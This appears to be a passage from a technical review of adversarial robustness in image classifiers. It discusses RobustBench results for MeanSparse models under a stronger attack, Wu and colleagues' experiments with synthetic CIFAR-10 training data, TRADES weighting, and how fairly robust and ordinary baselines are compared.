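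RobustBench reports that a stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 leader, a MeanSparse model, from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network it modifies. It also reports that the CIFAR-100 leader, another MeanSparse model, drops from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the network it modifies, so the apparent gains from MeanSparse disappear on both tracks.

Synthetic training images account for much of the progress on CIFAR. Wu and colleagues used 50 million images from a diffusion model and varied their share of the training data. These are the results for their smaller transformer on CIFAR-10, under a 40-step PGD attack:

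| Share of synthetic images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes much of the loss. The comparison probably overstates the effect for other networks, because transformers overfit small datasets easily and Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping. If the diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 original images, those images already contained the information needed for better accuracy, and direct robust training did not extract it.

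More data also changed the effect of weighting robustness more heavily. In the original TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, a larger weight on the robustness term lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained with synthetic data and found that raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered both standard accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

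However, additional training data cannot explain all the progress. The average standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, and Bunzel counts only one of the 30 models as using additional data.

Published comparisons may also understate how much accuracy robust training still loses. Most of the ordinary baselines are networks trained on the original images, while some of the robust networks were trained with millions of synthetic ones. The leading ℓ2 model on CIFAR-10, for example, scores 0.17 points above its ordinary baseline, but nobody has shown that it would match an ordinary network trained on the same data.
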